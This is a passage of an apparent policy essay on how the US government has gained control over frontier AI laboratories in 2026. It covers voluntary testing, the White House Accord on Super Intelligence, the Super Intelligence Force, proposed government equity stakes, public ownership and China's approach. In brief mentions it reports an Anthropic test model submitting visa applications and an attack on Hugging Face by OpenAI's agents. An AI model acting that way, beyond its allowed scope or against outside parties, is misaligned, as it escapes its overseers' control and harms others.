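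| Export and secrecy rules | Done | Chip controls since 2022; an 18-day restriction on two Anthropic models |
| Licensing | Proposed | The June 2026 executive order rejected it |
| Compelled production | Threatened | Officials told Anthropic they might use the Defense Production Act |
| Part-ownership | Done for Intel; proposed for laboratories | The president and OpenAI both discussed government stakes |
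| Full ownership or monopoly | Absent | A draft Senate bill mentioned "potential nationalization" |
| Outside the ladder: voluntary testing | Done | Laboratories could give the government models up to 30 days before release |

The US government is not the main funder of AI, and this is probably the most important difference from nuclear technology. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to CNA's *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. The US would have to spend far more than that to become the main funder of AI.

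Voluntary testing gives the government information and leaves the company free to release its model. The Cairo Review reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to some testing by a Commerce Department centre, although the department quickly took down the web page announcing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The White House withdrew a draft executive order in late May, and President Trump signed a slightly different one on June 2. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists the order's aims as promoting innovation, hardening computer systems against attack and protecting American technology from theft. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

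In early August officials reviewed the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), the government promised to protect the companies' intellectual property, and the framework included confidentiality and cybersecurity requirements. The framework also included a classified threshold.

Testing may not be entirely voluntary in practice. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access to their models, whatever the order says. Their belief was reasonable, because the government had just restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. But a company that submits to testing because it fears an export order can stop once the fear passes, whereas under a licensing law it would still need permission.

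Some laboratories have asked for stronger government powers than the president wants. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and in November 2026 Dario Amodei asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt dangerous development. Neither request became law.

The government has not increased its control step by step. It restricted two models and then lifted the restriction, and it threatened to compel production but blacklisted the supplier instead. It also took shares in Intel without first licensing the company or compelling it to act.

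### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The first of its four steps makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely. The others call for internal controls, an internal team working with external auditors, and a board committee to oversee them, according to Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to ‘self-police’*.

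Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but Trump promised the same day never to stifle the technology. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

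The accord closely resembles American rules on company accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, requires listed companies to maintain internal financial controls, hire an outside auditor and have independent directors oversee the audit. A federal board inspects those auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. Under the accord, by contrast, each AI company chooses its own auditor and faces no stated penalty for ignoring the findings. Accountants have also had centuries to agree on what counts as a profit, while there is much less agreement on what an AI auditor should check.

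Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting, but neither company is among the signatories. Their absence from the list matters because laboratories rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. Amazon's researchers had found the weakness that led to the restriction on Anthropic. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI.

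Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force on October 4. He had said he would model it on the Space Force, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but it is a task force of officials, not a branch of the military. Clayton, a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in technology. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

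The Force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days from then, until about February 12, 2027, to recommend what the government should do about AI. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that under the charter, the Force is to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents "under existing authorities". At its first official meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

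The Force's leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated", and Michael is to build a system for reporting breaches and hacks. Stan describes the Force's first case as an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force has no obvious powers of its own, but the warning carries some weight because Ferguson's agency can investigate companies and Michael wrote the memo that justified blacklisting Anthropic.

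The Justice Department announced a matching task force on November 5 to coordinate investigations, recommend enforcement priorities and act as the department's main contact with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it is also meant to protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, and to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It absorbs the work of an earlier group that the department set up to challenge state AI laws. So the task force may do at least as much to protect AI companies from government control as to impose it.

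On December 3, administration officials and the signatories set dates for some of the accord's steps. The companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by December 31, CNA reports. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have a board committee meet by the same date. These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, though not necessarily what the auditor found.

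The nearest historical parallel is biotechnology in the late 1970s, when voluntary compliance with guidelines helped companies avoid a law. But those guidelines were getting looser, and if the Force recommends stricter rules, the accord's signatories will find voluntary compliance harder. Congress might also be less patient after the November elections. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate how these companies have dealt with Trump.

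### Is the government becoming a shareholder?

The federal government has taken stakes in far more companies under Trump than it usually does in peacetime, but fewer than the 41 reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. That figure comes from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes such deals. According to the institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, 15 of the 41 deals had closed, four had closed in part, and 22 had only been announced. Some of the closed deals gave the government only a right to buy shares later.

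The largest deal was with Intel, and it shows that a large stake can bring little control. In August 2025, days after Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, the government agreed to take about 10% of the company in return for $8.9 billion from grants it had already awarded. The government got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. Trump seems to have had more power over Intel by making demands as president than the government has as a shareholder.

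The AI laboratories have no multibillion-dollar federal grants that officials could convert into shares, so the government would have to buy the shares or persuade the companies to give them away. On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI, under a plan in which other leading developers would do the same.

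A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. By February the government had committed only about $10 billion to all its stakes in companies, mostly Intel. Buying 5% of Anthropic at its November share price would cost about $100 billion. A gift of shares is therefore much more realistic than a purchase, but even a gift would probably need congressional approval, as Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* reports.

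Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, says that OpenAI wanted its offer of a stake to ease political pressure. The timing fits, since the offer became public days after OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6. But Altman first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, well before the trouble over Anthropic's models, so pressure can't be the whole explanation.

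By early December nobody had announced a deal. The defence bill then before the Senate would let the Pentagon buy stakes until 2037 in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, but it does not list AI laboratories. Trump said on November 23 that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about the legal risks, including accusations of insider trading. The worry is sensible, because a president who decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China knows things that would move its share price.

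### Should the public own part of them?

Altman argues for public stakes to share the gains from AI. His model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend each year. The economic case for this is good. If AI does a lot of the work people now do, income will move from wages to the owners of AI companies, and the US government relies heavily on taxing wages. It could tax company profits instead, but a fast-growing company may report no profit for years while its shares rise in value. A public fund that held the shares would benefit from that rise.

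But a 5% stake in OpenAI, spread across about 340 million Americans, comes to only around $125 each, once. If a fund paid out 4% of its value every year, each person would get $5 a year. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, which would give ten times as much. If the government had to compensate OpenAI's shareholders in full, though, half of the company would have cost $426 billion at the March valuation. Anthropic has suggested paying Americans a "digital dividend" out of taxes on the AI sector, according to Rai in *OpenAI discusses giving US govt 5% stake*. This would share some of the money without making the government an owner.

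A better argument for public ownership is about control. Investors in a private laboratory want it to grow, and a laboratory that slows down to make its models safer may lose business to one that doesn't. A public owner could accept lower profits. If it owned several laboratories, it could also make them share their safety work and stop racing each other. Voters can also remove a government, but they have no say over who runs OpenAI.

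The think tank R Street argues that the historical evidence is firmly against this. Its best example is Renault. In 2015 the carmaker's board wanted to keep a rule of one vote per share, but a new French law gave long-term shareholders, including the state, double votes. According to R Street, the government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its holding from 15% to almost 20%, a minority stake but enough to block the board's resolution. R Street also points out that the Trump administration used its special "golden share" in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing a plant in Illinois.

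R Street's claim that state ownership reliably causes stagnation is much weaker. R Street blames Germany's slow broadband on the government's stake in Deutsche Telekom and says competition worked better in Scandinavia. But the Norwegian state owns more than half of Telenor, the country's main telecoms company, and the Swedish state has a large stake in Telia. R Street also concedes that Airbus managed to challenge Boeing despite political interference. It doesn't discuss TSMC, which began in 1987 with nearly half its capital from Taiwan's government and now makes most of the world's advanced chips. State owners have backed both failures and successes, so state ownership alone probably doesn't explain either.

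In a separate essay, the R Street Institute describes how the Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines from competition until Congress abolished it. The airlines were private, so this is an argument against a certain kind of regulation. The essay is more persuasive about speech. Millions of people ask AI models about politics, and a government with a say in how a laboratory runs could press it to change its models' answers. A federal judge found in August that this administration had already retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A state-owned Anthropic could hardly have refused, as the company did, to help with mass surveillance.

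The two arguments for public ownership support opposite kinds of stake. A fund meant only to share the money should hold many non-voting shares, while a government that only wants to veto dangerous decisions could hold one golden share with no claim on the profits. Combining the two is risky because an official who blocked a dangerous but profitable model would lose public money. The Intel stake is close to the first kind and the U.S. Steel share to the second. OpenAI's offer, as reported, does not specify whether the stake would carry votes.

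### What does China do?

China is a useful test because its government could take over an AI company with far less legal trouble than the US government could. The Chinese government has not nationalised the country's leading developers. The Cairo Review calls its approach "state steering", and the tools include cybersecurity reviews, data rules and partnerships with state-owned companies. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the importance of private companies to the economy.

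The Chinese state has sometimes gained influence over technology companies by taking very small stakes in them. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. That probably gives the Chinese government more influence over company decisions than the US government gets from its 10% of Intel.

According to the Cairo Review, China holds back because seizing a laboratory would damage it. The best engineers might leave, and managers might spend their time pleasing officials. This is plausible, and if it's right, the US government has a practical reason as well as legal ones not to seize its AI companies. Beijing has also let companies such as Moonshot publish their models' weights, which it would be unlikely to do if it regarded them as state secrets.

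The evidence from China fits the forecast of soft nationalisation better than it fits Aschenbrenner's. But private ownership gives a company less independence from the state in China than in the US. A Chinese company can't challenge an informal request from the Communist Party in court, as Anthropic did when it sued two US government departments, so Beijing may already have most of the control that a takeover would give it.

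### Which forecast fits best so far?

Soft nationalisation best fits the events up to December 2026. The government has used procurement, export orders and informal pressure on companies that remain privately owned. Its supporters also made a riskier prediction, which has held so far under Trump, that the US would not choose to slow frontier AI without an international agreement that included rivals such as China.

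The forecast deserves only moderate credit, though, because "many powers, gradually increasing" describes how governments treat most important industries. The increase hasn't been very gradual or steady either. Officials lifted the June restriction after 18 days, and the rule on model weights never took effect. The forecast also assumed that national security would be the reason for each new power, but the proposals for public stakes are more about sharing wealth, and the government let chipmakers sell to China partly for a share of the revenue.

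Bremmer and Suleyman were right that AI companies would become rich and hard to replace. The Pentagon needed months to stop using Claude, and the companies helped set the dates for implementing the accord. But Anthropic switched off its best models within hours of the Commerce Department's letter in June. Companies that rivalled states in power would have been harder to control, at least for their home government.

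Aschenbrenner's forecast can't be judged until the end of 2028. The closest thing to a government project so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump compared to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025. It uses AI and the Energy Department's laboratories to speed up scientific research, but it doesn't put the government in charge of developing frontier models.

He expected officials to do little until the danger was obvious, so the lack of a project in 2026 is only weak evidence against his prediction. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards much tighter control: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a development that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock from China. The first three had arguably happened by the end of the summer, with Anthropic's Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and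 the Pentagon's reliance on Claude. But the government's broadest response was a voluntary accord and a task force with 120 days to report, so a Manhattan Project by 2028 looks somewhat less likely than it did in 2024.
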